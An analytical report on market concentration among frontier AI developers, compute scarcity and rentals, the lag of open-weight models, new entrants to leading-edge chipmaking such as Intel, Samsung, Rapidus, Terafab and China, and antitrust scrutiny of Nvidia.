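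The index is much higher when calculated from revenue. If the six Chinese firms divided their tenth equally, and OpenAI and Anthropic earned equal amounts, which gives the lowest possible index, it would be about 4,150 for those eight companies. Google and others sell AI too, so the true figure is probably lower. If Google earned all the remaining revenue, the index would be at least about 2,900, however much Google earned. It would drop under 1,800 only if many smaller companies together earned more than half as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

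The compute estimates from the previous section also suggest more concentration than Akimitsu found. Epoch AI's median figures for the five American developers at the end of 2025 give an index of about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 developers with equal compute. The index was about 2,200 a year earlier, so the balance among the five barely changed while compute grew fourfold. Adding other developers lowers the index. If China's six leading firms split half of that country's compute equally, the index would be about 1,760, just below the US threshold.

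Akimitsu's developer index has a different problem. Its sample probably includes many models that are notable but not frontier models. It counts 164 models in 2025, but Epoch AI, whose data it uses, defined a frontier model in 2025 as one among the five largest by training compute when it came out. It is hard to see how 164 models could have met that definition in one year. The index also counts each release equally, so a company that publishes ten small models gets ten times the weight of one that publishes a single leading model. Its coverage seems to change too, since the yearly totals were 30, 121, 168 and 164 from 2022 to 2025, followed by only 23 in the first seven months of 2026.

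Akimitsu's claim that the market is contested is better supported. The OECD found that companies offering the best combination of quality and price usually keep that lead for only a few months. No model since GPT-4 has led Epoch AI's index for much more than three months. But a small group can compete fiercely. Between September 2024 and mid-2025, the record on that index passed back and forth between only two companies, OpenAI and Google.

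### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX is the clearest example of a developer that fell behind despite having chips. Its Colossus data centre in Memphis took 122 days to build in 2024, and Musk says the company has since added over a million AI chips. 郑, citing the *New York Times*, reports that in August 2026 Musk briefly renamed a group chat for the company's AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". Musk also told some engineers to justify their GPU use every week and warned that people could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs.

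Anthropic's deal in May covered about 325,000 GPUs, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), and Google's deal followed within weeks. Anthropic has since enlarged its contracts, and expects its monthly payment to rise from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX completes delivery, which should happen in December. The contracts run until 2029, but after the first months of 2027 either side can end them with 90 days' notice, so the $120.5 billion is a maximum, and much of it may never be paid.

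*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that renting out AI compute now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, although 郑 attributes that share to the whole AI unit.

Part of the explanation is that SpaceX couldn't use all of its hardware well. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Those GPUs were less useful to Grok than their number suggests. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) offers three other reasons for the deals: SpaceX wanted revenue before its stock-market listing, compute was scarce, and the company may be better than others at building data centres. Alderson thinks all three probably played a part.

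The shortage also gave SpaceX a reason to rent out its GPUs rather than train frontier models on them. At Google's price of about $8,400 per GPU a month, a 90-day training run on 100,000 GPUs would cost SpaceX $2.5 billion in lost rent. A developer expecting to produce only the fourth-best model might reasonably prefer the rent. Scarce chips can therefore reduce the number of developers even when the developer that drops out owns plenty of them.

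### Money, power, people, data and customers

Developers with enough money can still get chips during a shortage. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, agreed in June 2026 to rent current Nvidia chips in Colossus 2 for $150 million a month, and got access immediately (Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026)). Either side can leave with 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Reflection's commitment was at most roughly $900 million, much less than a three-year lease would have required. At Google's price per GPU, the monthly payment would cover about 18,000 GPUs, less than a fifth of the cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra. At that scale, Reflection seems to be limited by its budget.

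Money is not enough either, since SpaceX and Meta had far more of it than most of their rivals. A developer can also start with relatively little. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, about what it spent every four days in the third quarter of 2026. Investors and customers funded the increase as its models improved.

Electricity and sites limit how fast the whole industry can grow. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. Data centres used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites projections of 6.7 to 12 percent for 2028. But it is hard to find a frontier developer that fell back because it lacked power. SpaceX was unusually good at getting sites running and still lost its place at the frontier. Anthropic was short of sites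 and rented one, with over 300 megawatts of capacity available within a month. Since developers can rent capacity that already has a grid connection, power probably affects who owns data centres more than who trains models.

A shortage of researchers is a more plausible limit. In mid-2025, Epoch AI still listed Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta's largest model, as in training. Meta reorganised its AI work that summer and offered very large pay packages to researchers at rival companies. Its Muse Spark model followed less than a year later. This is consistent with Meta having lacked researchers more than chips, but the compute available to its developers also quadrupled during 2025, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

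DeepSeek is the reverse case, with a strong research team and comparatively few chips. Its R1 and xAI's Grok 3 came out within a month of each other in early 2025 and scored almost the same, 139.3 and 138.7, though Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took about 90 times as much training compute. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek, because R1 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering, and xAI's small reasoning model scored 140.7. Still, if chips mattered most, 90 times the compute should have produced a much better model.

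**Data** is the least likely limit. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI had the posts on X, yet both fell behind, while Anthropic kept up without owning a social network or search engine. Records of people using AI for real work may be more valuable. They could be one reason SpaceX paid so much for Cursor, though the purchase also brought customers and engineers.

The clearest difference between the successful developers and the others is their **customers**. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that revenue and usage grew at a yearly rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for tenfold (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic ran so short of compute that it counted use during busy hours more heavily towards subscribers' limits. The shortage cost it money and annoyed its users, but the demand also gave it the revenue and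 credibility with investors to outbid others for SpaceX's chips.

Winning customers depends partly on chip supply, because good models attract customers and need chips. A developer may fail to win customers because it couldn't get enough compute early on. Even so, in 2026 chips seem to have gone to the developers that could earn the most from them rather than to those first in line, and the others had to accept less compute or drop out.

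### Cheaper training and the open-weight gap

If developers can train good models with far fewer chips, a limited chip supply should leave room for more developers. The best evidence that they can comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many of these models come from Chinese companies that have much less compute than their American rivals.

Epoch AI put the lag of the best open models behind the best closed ones at three months in October 2025, and at four months on average since January 2026. The gap is wider on some tests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

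The best open developers' scores in May 2026 put them outside the six-month rule, although the four-month average would put them within it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored higher than GPT-5, which was eight months older, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. That puts it between five and eight months behind. The 8-point average gap also corresponds to about seven months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. "Half a year behind" is probably a fairer summary than "four months behind".

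That is still impressive given the difference in resources. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after it, with about an eleventh of the training compute, if Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5 is right. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given score by two thirds every year. Matching GPT-5 with an eleventh of its compute would then take

$$\frac{\ln 11}{\ln 3} \approx 2.2 \text{ years}.$$

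Moonshot got close in a quarter of that time, so it probably also had the advantages of a follower described earlier.

The main reply to the efficiency objection is that the largest buyers can use better methods too. Let A be the efficiency of training, so that a developer with compute C gets the results that AC would have given before. The scaling law from the first section becomes

$$L = k\,(AC)^{-a}.$$

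If one developer has ten times the compute of another, its error is 10⁻ᵃ times the other's, whatever the value of A. With a = 0.05, the larger developer's error is about 11 percent lower. If a new method doubles A for everyone, both errors fall by about 3 percent and the 11 percent difference remains.

Efficiency therefore helps newcomers reach any fixed level of quality, but doesn't help them catch a leader who adopts the same methods. Companies that sell translation or routine office help may need only a fixed level, and there could be dozens of them, but frontier developers have to keep up with a level that keeps rising. Open-weight developers publish much of what they learn, while the leading American companies keep most of their findings secret.

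Developers' spending so far fits the reply, since cheaper training does not appear to have led them to buy less compute. R1's low training cost became widely known in January 2025, and the five American developers ended that year with four times the compute they had at its start.

The reply would weaken if extra compute stopped producing improvements that customers notice. The leaders would then gain little from their larger clusters, and efficient followers could catch up. The index shows little sign of this. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, never by less than four. DeepSeek was about three points behind the leader when it released R1 and nine points behind at the end of 2025, even with a newer and better model.

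## Who is trying to enter advanced chipmaking now

The chip shortage and TSMC's high margins ought to attract competitors, and several well-funded groups are trying to compete. Samsung and Intel already run advanced fabs and want orders from other companies. Japan is paying for a new chipmaker, Rapidus, which licenses its process from IBM. SpaceX and Tesla plan to build their own huge plant, called Terafab, and China is developing a separate supply chain without EUV machines. In late 2026, none of them could replace TSMC as a maker of large AI accelerators for any customer who wants to buy, and money was not the main obstacle for most of them.

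### Intel looks for outside customers

Between 2021 and 2024 Intel spent about $93 billion on plants and equipment, roughly three quarters of what TSMC spent. It wanted to catch up with TSMC's technology and to make chips for other companies. It has made good progress on the technology. Its 18A process, a rival to TSMC's 2 nanometre node, went into production in 2025, and Intel uses it for its own processors.

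Intel's foundry division still has few outside customers. Its revenue rose 58 percent in a year, to $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026), but that includes what Intel's other divisions pay it to make Intel chips. Creative Strategies describes the external part as small. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that the division lost $1.9 billion in the quarter and that its programmes for external customers were unfinished. It lost 28 cents on each dollar of revenue, while TSMC made an operating profit of almost 59 cents. The loss was still smaller than in 2024, when the division lost an average of about $3.4 billion a quarter.

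The recovery of Intel's main business may make it harder for the company to win foundry customers. Xinhua reports that sales of Intel's data-centre and AI chips rose 78 percent in a year, and that chief executive Lip-Bu Tan called increasing the supply of Xeon server processors an immediate priority. That gives outside chip designers more reason to fear that Intel will put its own chips first.

The US government became one of Intel's largest shareholders in August 2025, when it agreed to take 433 million new shares, just under 10 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. All of the money came from grants the government had already awarded but not yet paid, so Intel mostly received money it had expected anyway, although the deal came with easier conditions. The $8.9 billion would cover about four and a half months of Intel's capital spending at its 2024 rate.

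The government took no board seat, but it got a warrant to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel stops owning a majority of its foundry business. The warrant makes selling the foundry less attractive to Intel's other shareholders, so a third leading-edge chipmaker is somewhat more likely to survive under its present owner. The warrant doesn't bring the foundry any orders, however. A month later, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and the two companies planned to develop processors together, but Nvidia did not promise to have Intel manufacture its GPUs.

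Intel warned in July 2025 that it might stop developing its next process, 14A, if it could not find a significant outside customer. Tesla has since said it will use 14A at Terafab, which is encouraging for Intel but depends on a plant that doesn't exist yet. Intel's finances remain fragile. It made a profit in the third quarter of 2026 but lost $11.4 billion over the first nine months, and its shares fell as much as 30 percent the day after it published the results, according to Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026).

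Intel can attract outside customers more easily with packaging than with fabrication. As Creative Strategies points out, a hyperscaler can send packaging work to Intel without risking its most important die on a process that few outsiders have used. This could relieve a packaging shortage, but it wouldn't add wafers while TSMC still made the dies.

### Samsung's yield problem

Samsung can pay for its foundry out of its memory business, which has benefited greatly from high DRAM prices. It had invested about $40 billion in Texas by September 2025, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To Samsung Austin Semiconductor* (2025), and the state added a $250 million grant for its new fab in Taylor. The federal government had awarded Samsung up to $4.7 billion in 2024.

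Samsung announced its Taylor fab in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024, but slowed the work because it had too few orders to fill the plant. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips to be made there until the end of 2033. The contract averages about $2 billion a year, which is roughly TSMC's revenue for four days.

Samsung started making 3 nanometre chips in June 2022, about six months before TSMC, using a new transistor design that TSMC did not adopt until its 2 nanometre chips. But too few of Samsung's chips worked, and large customers stayed with TSMC. By TrendForce's figures, Samsung had 7 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2025, compared with TSMC's 70 percent.

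Creative Strategies thinks Samsung's best offer is to supply logic, HBM and packaging together. A designer that can't get enough HBM might accept a weaker logic process to secure it. Creative Strategies also says that Samsung's yields still need to improve, that it has far less packaging capacity for outside customers than TSMC, and that it has yet to prove it can deliver in volume in its work for Tesla and the chip designer Groq.

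Samsung and Intel can also take orders that TSMC has no room for. Creative Strategies estimates that demand for leading-edge wafers is 110 to 120 percent of available capacity. The excess would be a lot of business for either company, but customers who came only because TSMC was full might go back once its new fabs open. Orders won for a particular strength, such as Samsung's memory or Intel's American packaging plants, would probably last longer.

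### Rapidus and its licence from IBM

Rapidus is a clearer test of what money can do, because it began with no fab, manufacturing process or customers. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, set it up in 2022 with ¥7.3 billion (about $50 million). The Japanese government has provided most of the money since. By late 2025, the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion and planned to raise the total to about ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion) by March 2028.

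Rapidus has estimated that it needs about ¥5 trillion (roughly $33 billion) to reach volume production, close to the $36 billion an entrant needed in the earlier illustration. Whatever the government doesn't fund has to come from private investors and lenders, who have been much more cautious.

IBM supplied Rapidus's manufacturing process. It had shown a 2 nanometre test chip in 2021, and Rapidus sent engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, to learn how to make it. This saved Rapidus years of basic research. But IBM has had no chip plants since it paid GlobalFoundries to take them. It therefore could not pass on any experience of making these chips in volume, so Rapidus has to find and remove most of the defects itself.

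Rapidus started up its pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and announced in July that it had made working 2 nanometre transistors. It planned to begin volume production in 2027. If it keeps to that schedule, it will have taken five years, the short end of C.C. Wei's estimate for a new node, even though it is using a process somebody else invented. Working transistors are also weak evidence of good yield, since a large accelerator die needs tens of billions of them with almost no faults.

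Rapidus wants to compete on speed. Fabs usually process wafers in batches for some steps. Rapidus plans to process every wafer individually, which should shorten the wait for finished chips and give its engineers more data for diagnosing problems. That may appeal to small chip designers who can't get much attention from TSMC. Tenstorrent, a small designer of AI chips, has worked with Rapidus, but by the end of 2025 no large accelerator designer had publicly committed to volume orders.

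Rapidus's planned scale is also a problem. Press reports put the first fab's eventual capacity at about 25,000 wafers a month, or 300,000 a year. The half-full fab in the earlier cost example had the same output, and its research cost per wafer was $9,000 higher than that of a producer with five full fabs. Japan's subsidies can cover the difference at 2 nanometres, but the government would have to cover it again at the next node unless Rapidus grew much larger.

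### Terafab

SpaceX and Tesla buy large numbers of chips and want to start making them. Their planned Terafab project would make logic and memory chips and package them under one roof in Grimes County, Texas. Because SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, the project would take a company with a frontier AI programme into chip manufacturing. The companies say they aim to produce enough hardware each year for one terawatt of compute.

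No supplier could equip a plant that size in the near future. At Dylan Patel's figure of 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, a terawatt would take 3,500 machines, five times the roughly 700 that may exist by 2030. Analysts at Bernstein put the capital cost at $5 trillion to $13 trillion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon’s Terafab Is Moving at “Light Speed”* (2026).

The announced cost has changed a lot. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts it at about $20 billion in March 2026 and $25 billion in April. A May application to Grimes County gave $55 billion for the initial phases and $119 billion if SpaceX builds all of them. In August, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) put the first phase at just over $16.8 billion. One large leading-edge fab costs more than that, even without memory or packaging lines, so the first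 phase will probably be a fairly small plant by TSMC's standards.

Most of the money would have to come from the companies themselves. In May, SpaceX hoped to raise around $75 billion from its stock-market listing, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026). It also earns money by renting out compute. Once Anthropic is paying it $3.1 billion a month, less than six months' rent would equal the cost of the first phase, although SpaceX has to pay expenses out of that rent and Anthropic can end the contracts early. Texas's grant of $30 million is less than 0.2 percent of the cost. Grimes County's commissioners also voted 4–1 for a tax abatement, according to Texas Border Business' *SpaceX’s Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas*. The abatement could be worth much more than the grant over the life of the plant.

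HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) reports that Terafab would license Intel's 14A process and Elon Musk's team would build and operate the plant, under an arrangement that Tan confirmed in October. The site also reports that Terafab has begun ordering tools from ASML and three other large equipment makers. GlobalFoundries set a precedent for licensing when it gave up its own 14 nanometre process and made chips with Samsung's. But GlobalFoundries already had working fabs and thousands of experienced staff, and Samsung was already making chips with the process, whereas Intel has not yet produced 14A in volume.

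Terafab has started hiring experienced people. TechNews' *聘英特爾 18 年資歷經理人任總監，Elon Musk 千億美元 Terafab 計畫展開* (2026) reports that Terafab recruited Gary Jiang, a manager with nearly 18 years at Intel, as a director. It will need many more people with such experience, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel are all expanding in the same part of the country.

When SpaceX filed its listing documents in May, it disclosed only a "general framework" with Tesla for the project, with no agreed financial terms or timetable, and warned that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay involved, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (2026) reports that construction of a second, related site at Tesla's Austin campus began in April. Work on the Grimes County plant should start by the end of the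 year, according to Manufacturing Dive, and neither site has produced a commercial chip.

### Who would run the plant

Musk confirmed on 3 October that Terafab was talking to TSMC. Four days later he rejected rumours that TSMC would take over. He said that SpaceX and Tesla would build and run the plant themselves and that TSMC could sublease part of it (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*). On 15 October Wei told analysts that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. He was open to various forms of ownership, including a joint venture, but insisted that "the fab has to be run by TSMC".

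The disagreement is also about manufacturing know-how. *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* (박, 2026) reports that Musk wants to start with standard tools, modify them to process more wafers, and design new ones wherever production gets held up. To do that, Terafab's engineers would need to know the manufacturing process in detail. People in the industry told the outlet that chipmakers were wary of sharing know-how with a customer that might become a competitor. Wei didn't give this as the reason for TSMC's condition, but it would be a sensible one, because a chipmaker's process is its main asset and TSMC has plenty of other customers.

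In early November, Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen*, relayed a report from the trade paper Digitimes that Musk might let TSMC build and operate the Terafab plant after all. Neither side had announced a deal. Intel's role under such a deal is also unclear, since Intel and TSMC would hardly want their engineers working side by side on rival processes.

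If Musk's companies run Terafab, it will add a chipmaker, but not one that other AI developers can buy from. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reports that the plant would serve only Musk's companies, making processors for Tesla's robots and driverless cars and for SpaceX's planned data centres in orbit. These chips are for running AI models, so the plant might do little to help train frontier models, even at SpaceXAI.

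Other developers could still benefit indirectly. If the world's foundries make 100 wafers and Musk's companies buy five, everyone else gets 95. If Terafab makes those five instead, everyone else can have all 100. This works only if Terafab doesn't take machines that other foundries would have bought. If ASML has already sold all the scanners it can make, one that goes to Terafab is one that TSMC or Samsung can't have, and an inexperienced operator would probably get fewer good chips out of it. SpaceX could also rent out data centres full of Terafab's chips, as it does now with Nvidia's. Anthropic or Google would then rely on a rival developer to make the chips as well as house them.

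If TSMC runs the plant, the chips are more likely to work and other customers are more likely to get some of them. The number of chipmakers would stay the same, and TSMC's share of advanced manufacturing would probably rise. Chen (2026), in *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*, calls TSMC's control of the fab non-negotiable. TSMC can insist on this because its capacity will sell out with or without Musk. According to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ, SpaceX disclosed that it has no long-term contracts with many of its chip suppliers. This puts it in a weaker position than TSMC and helps explain why it wants a fab.

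### China without EUV machines

China has spent more public money on chipmaking than any of these projects. The central government and its partners put about ¥687 billion ($95 billion) into three national chip funds between 2014 and 2024, and local governments have invested heavily too. The funds cover the whole industry, from tools to memory, so only part of the money went to advanced logic. SMIC, the country's largest foundry, had capital spending of $7.3 billion in 2024, or 91 percent of its $8.0 billion revenue, while TSMC spends about 35 percent. A private company could not sustain SMIC's rate for long, but state investors share the cost of many of SMIC's fabs.

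Export controls keep SMIC from buying EUV machines, so it makes its 7 and 5 nanometre chips with repeated passes on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners. It prints part of a pattern, etches it, and prints another part in the gaps, up to four times for a single layer. If a process adds 30 passes and each ruins 1 percent of the dies, 74 percent survive the extra passes (0.99³⁰).

The *Financial Times* reported in early 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for chips at these nodes and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If the price was per wafer, a working die from SMIC cost at least four times as much. The same newspaper reported that by February 2025 Huawei's yield on its Ascend accelerators was close to 40 percent, double the figure of a year earlier. Doubling the yield doubles the number of working chips the same machines can produce, so a good part of China's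 recent growth in output may have come from manufacturing experience.

SMIC has an advantage that Intel and Rapidus lack. Huawei can't order advanced chips from TSMC, so it buys from SMIC even when the chips are expensive and late. This gives SMIC the volume it needs to improve, and gives Huawei's engineers a strong reason to help.

Huawei's recent output overstates what China can make alone, because it relied on foreign dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million accelerator dies from TSMC through intermediaries. Samsung may have shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, enough for 875,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight each. When those stocks run out, domestic memory will also limit Huawei's output.

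Chinese companies are developing replacements for foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). ChangXin has been developing HBM3, which is two versions behind the HBM4 that Samsung and SK Hynix now sell. In September 2025, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 generation would use HBM of its own design. The faster version, planned for the end of 2026, was to have 144 gigabytes of memory and move 4 terabytes a second, half the capacity and bandwidth of Nvidia's B300.

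An EUV machine will take longer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype in early 2025. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Even 2030 would be fast compared with ASML, which delivered its first development machines in 2006, 13 years before chipmakers began using EUV in volume production. A follower can avoid some dead ends, though, because it knows which approach works.

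Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Bloomberg later reported that it planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. On paper, a 910C has roughly 80 percent of an H100's computing power, so 600,000 of them would equal about 480,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped four times that much computing power in Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Huawei may have made more chips than it planned, and its newer chips are better, but the gap between its output and Broadcom's TPU shipments is very large.

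The same gap is visible in individual data centres. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. This is consistent with the estimate that only about a tenth of the world's AI compute has gone to China, though comparing two sites can't establish the gap between the countries, since Chinese companies may spread their chips over more sites.

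Chinese developers use Huawei's chips to serve models to users, but training on them has been harder. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. The *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips in 2025, ran into persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia's. Serving models on Huawei's chips still helps developers train new ones, because it frees scarce Nvidia chips.

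### What the money could not buy

| Attempt | Money | Process | Customers | Position in late 2026 | Main lack besides money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $93 billion of capital spending in 2021–2024; $8.9 billion US government stake | Its own 18A, then 14A | Mostly Intel | Volume production; foundry losing money | Outside customers |
| Samsung | About $40 billion in Texas, mostly its own | Its own 2 nanometre process | Samsung, Tesla and others | Volume production | High yields on large dies |
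| Rapidus | About $19 billion of state money planned by March 2028 | IBM's 2 nanometre process | A few small designers | Volume production planned for 2027 | Manufacturing experience and large customers |
| Terafab | $16.8 billion at first, up to $119 billion, mostly from SpaceX and Tesla | Intel's 14A | SpaceX and Tesla | No commercial output; talks with TSMC | Manufacturing experience |
| China | About $95 billion in three national funds, plus local money | 7 and 5 nanometres without EUV | Huawei and other Chinese designers | Volume production at high cost | EUV machines and advanced HBM |

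Most of these attempts face the same circular problem. A chipmaker needs large orders to improve its yield, but customers want to see a good yield before they place large orders. Money can keep a company going while it tries to break in. Japan is funding Rapidus this way, and Samsung supports its foundry with profits from memory chips. But money can't speed up the learning much, because engineers have to run wafers, find the faults and try again, and each round takes months.

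China and Terafab avoid the circle by having guaranteed customers. China's case suggests that this works to a degree, since SMIC's yields rose once Huawei had no other supplier. But Huawei's chips cost more and perform worse than they would if TSMC made them, and the same could happen to Tesla's and SpaceX's chips. Unlike Huawei, Tesla and SpaceX can buy from TSMC or Samsung instead, so Terafab's guarantee is much weaker, especially if its first chips are late.

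For AI developers outside China, Samsung and Intel are the most likely sources of extra wafers before 2030. A few large orders from accelerator designers would help Samsung and Intel more than another government grant. Rapidus might add a small amount towards the end of the decade. Terafab's quickest route to good chips is probably to accept TSMC's condition, which would make the industry's most expensive new project another TSMC fab.

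## What competition law can do about the chip supply chain

New chipmakers are unlikely to relieve the shortage before 2030, so some critics want competition authorities to act against existing suppliers. Authorities have stopped several chip mergers or attached conditions to them, but have done much less about how companies sell AI chips. When the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* came out in November 2025, no authority had completed an enforcement case directly about AI infrastructure. The main investigations of Nvidia were still open a year later.

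### What an authority has to prove

A company can usually be a monopoly and earn large profits from its own inventions without breaking the law. To act against its conduct, an authority has to define a market, show that the company dominates it, and identify behaviour that harms competition. It also needs jurisdiction over the company.

Dominance would probably be the easiest part of a case against Nvidia to prove. European courts presume dominance when a company has more than half of a market. Nvidia has about 86 percent of accelerator sales, and it used 59 percent of CoWoS packaging in 2025, where the total includes the chips Google and Amazon make for themselves. Japan's competition authority found more competition in chips for running finished models than in chips for training them, according to the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Competition in AI infrastructure* (2026).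 A case limited to training chips should therefore be easier to prove than one covering all accelerators.

Harmful conduct is harder to establish, as cases about rebates show. Suppose a cloud company needs 100 accelerators and rivals can supply at most 30 of them. The leader charges 100 each, or 90 each to a customer that buys only from it. Buying everything from the leader costs 9,000. Buying 70 at full price costs 7,000, so a rival can charge at most 2,000 for the other 30, or about 67 each. If P is the leader's full price, r the rebate and s the share of the order that rivals can supply, the most a rival can charge is

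$$P\left(1 - \frac{r}{s}\right).$$

If rivals could supply only 10 of the 100 chips, they would have to give those 10 away. A shortage makes s, the share of an order that rivals could supply, small because no rival has enough chips to replace most of an Nvidia order. It also lets a market leader punish customers who buy from rivals by delivering late instead of raising prices, and late deliveries leave less evidence.

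The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for rebates of this kind. The EU's courts annulled that part of the decision for weak economic analysis, but upheld a smaller part about payments to computer makers for delaying products with competitors' chips. The last appeal ended in 2024. In those 15 years TSMC overtook Intel in manufacturing and AI moved demand to Nvidia's GPUs, so even a complete victory would have come too late to matter much. An authority can act faster by ordering a company to suspend a practice while the case continues, as the Commission did with Broadcom's exclusivity agreements for TV and modem chips.

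Merger review is easier than a misconduct case because the authority has to show only that a deal would probably reduce competition. The deal must first meet the legal definition of a merger and, in many countries, a size threshold. Market studies require even less evidence, but most lead only to recommendations. General duties to supply customers fairly would usually require new laws. The EU's Digital Markets Act and similar laws were designed for online platforms and cover AI infrastructure only partly, through cloud services.

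### Mergers and deals that resemble them

The clearest success of merger review in this industry is Nvidia's failed attempt to buy Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. Nvidia agreed in 2020 to buy Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion. Authorities in the United States, Britain and the EU feared that Nvidia would restrict competitors' access to Arm's designs or make the designs work less well with competing products. The US Federal Trade Commission challenged the deal, and the companies abandoned it in February 2022.

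Authorities missed the importance of Nvidia's earlier purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company, for about $7 billion in 2020. The European Commission had cleared the deal unconditionally, reasoning that any abuse would affect only a small part of the GPU market. Mellanox's technology lets thousands of processors work together, and *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026) describes it as now at the heart of Nvidia's data-centre business. The Commission could hardly have foreseen the AI boom in 2019, but the case shows that merger review can depend heavily on forecasts when a market is changing quickly.

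The US Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured its deal with Groq, a designer of chips for running models, to avoid a merger review. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including its founder. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, values the deal at $20 billion, while Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, gives $17 billion. The licence is non-exclusive and Groq still exists, so officials would have to argue that the deal worked like a merger even though control of the company never changed hands (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). They could seek fines but are unlikely to undo the deal.

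When Microsoft hired key staff from the AI start-up Inflection and licensed its technology, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the deal was a merger under British law. It then cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Germany's competition authority found that the deal fell below its threshold for review. Several countries have given their authorities power to examine smaller deals, which would partly close this gap.

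The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's planned $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Nvidia has promised to keep the site open. In 2024 the European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides work among GPUs, after finding that Nvidia could not easily shut out rival software and would lose money by trying. Nvidia might have a stronger incentive to shut out rivals with Hugging Face. If steering developers towards its chips raised Nvidia's sales by 1 percent, it would bring in about $4.6 billion more a year at the October quarter's rate of revenue. Nvidia could not make those extra sales until it had chips to spare.

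### The investigations of Nvidia

| Authority | Subject | Start | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's deals, investments and sales practices | Under President Biden | Still open in October 2026 |
| US Justice Department | Groq licence and hiring | Soon after the December 2025 deal | Formal request for information |
| US Justice Department | Hugging Face purchase | Reported October 2026 | Questions about effects on competition |
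| France's Autorité de la concurrence | Nvidia's conduct | Raid in September 2023 | Near its end in July 2026, with no date for a ruling |
| China's market regulator | Competition law and the Mellanox conditions | December 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach in September 2025 |

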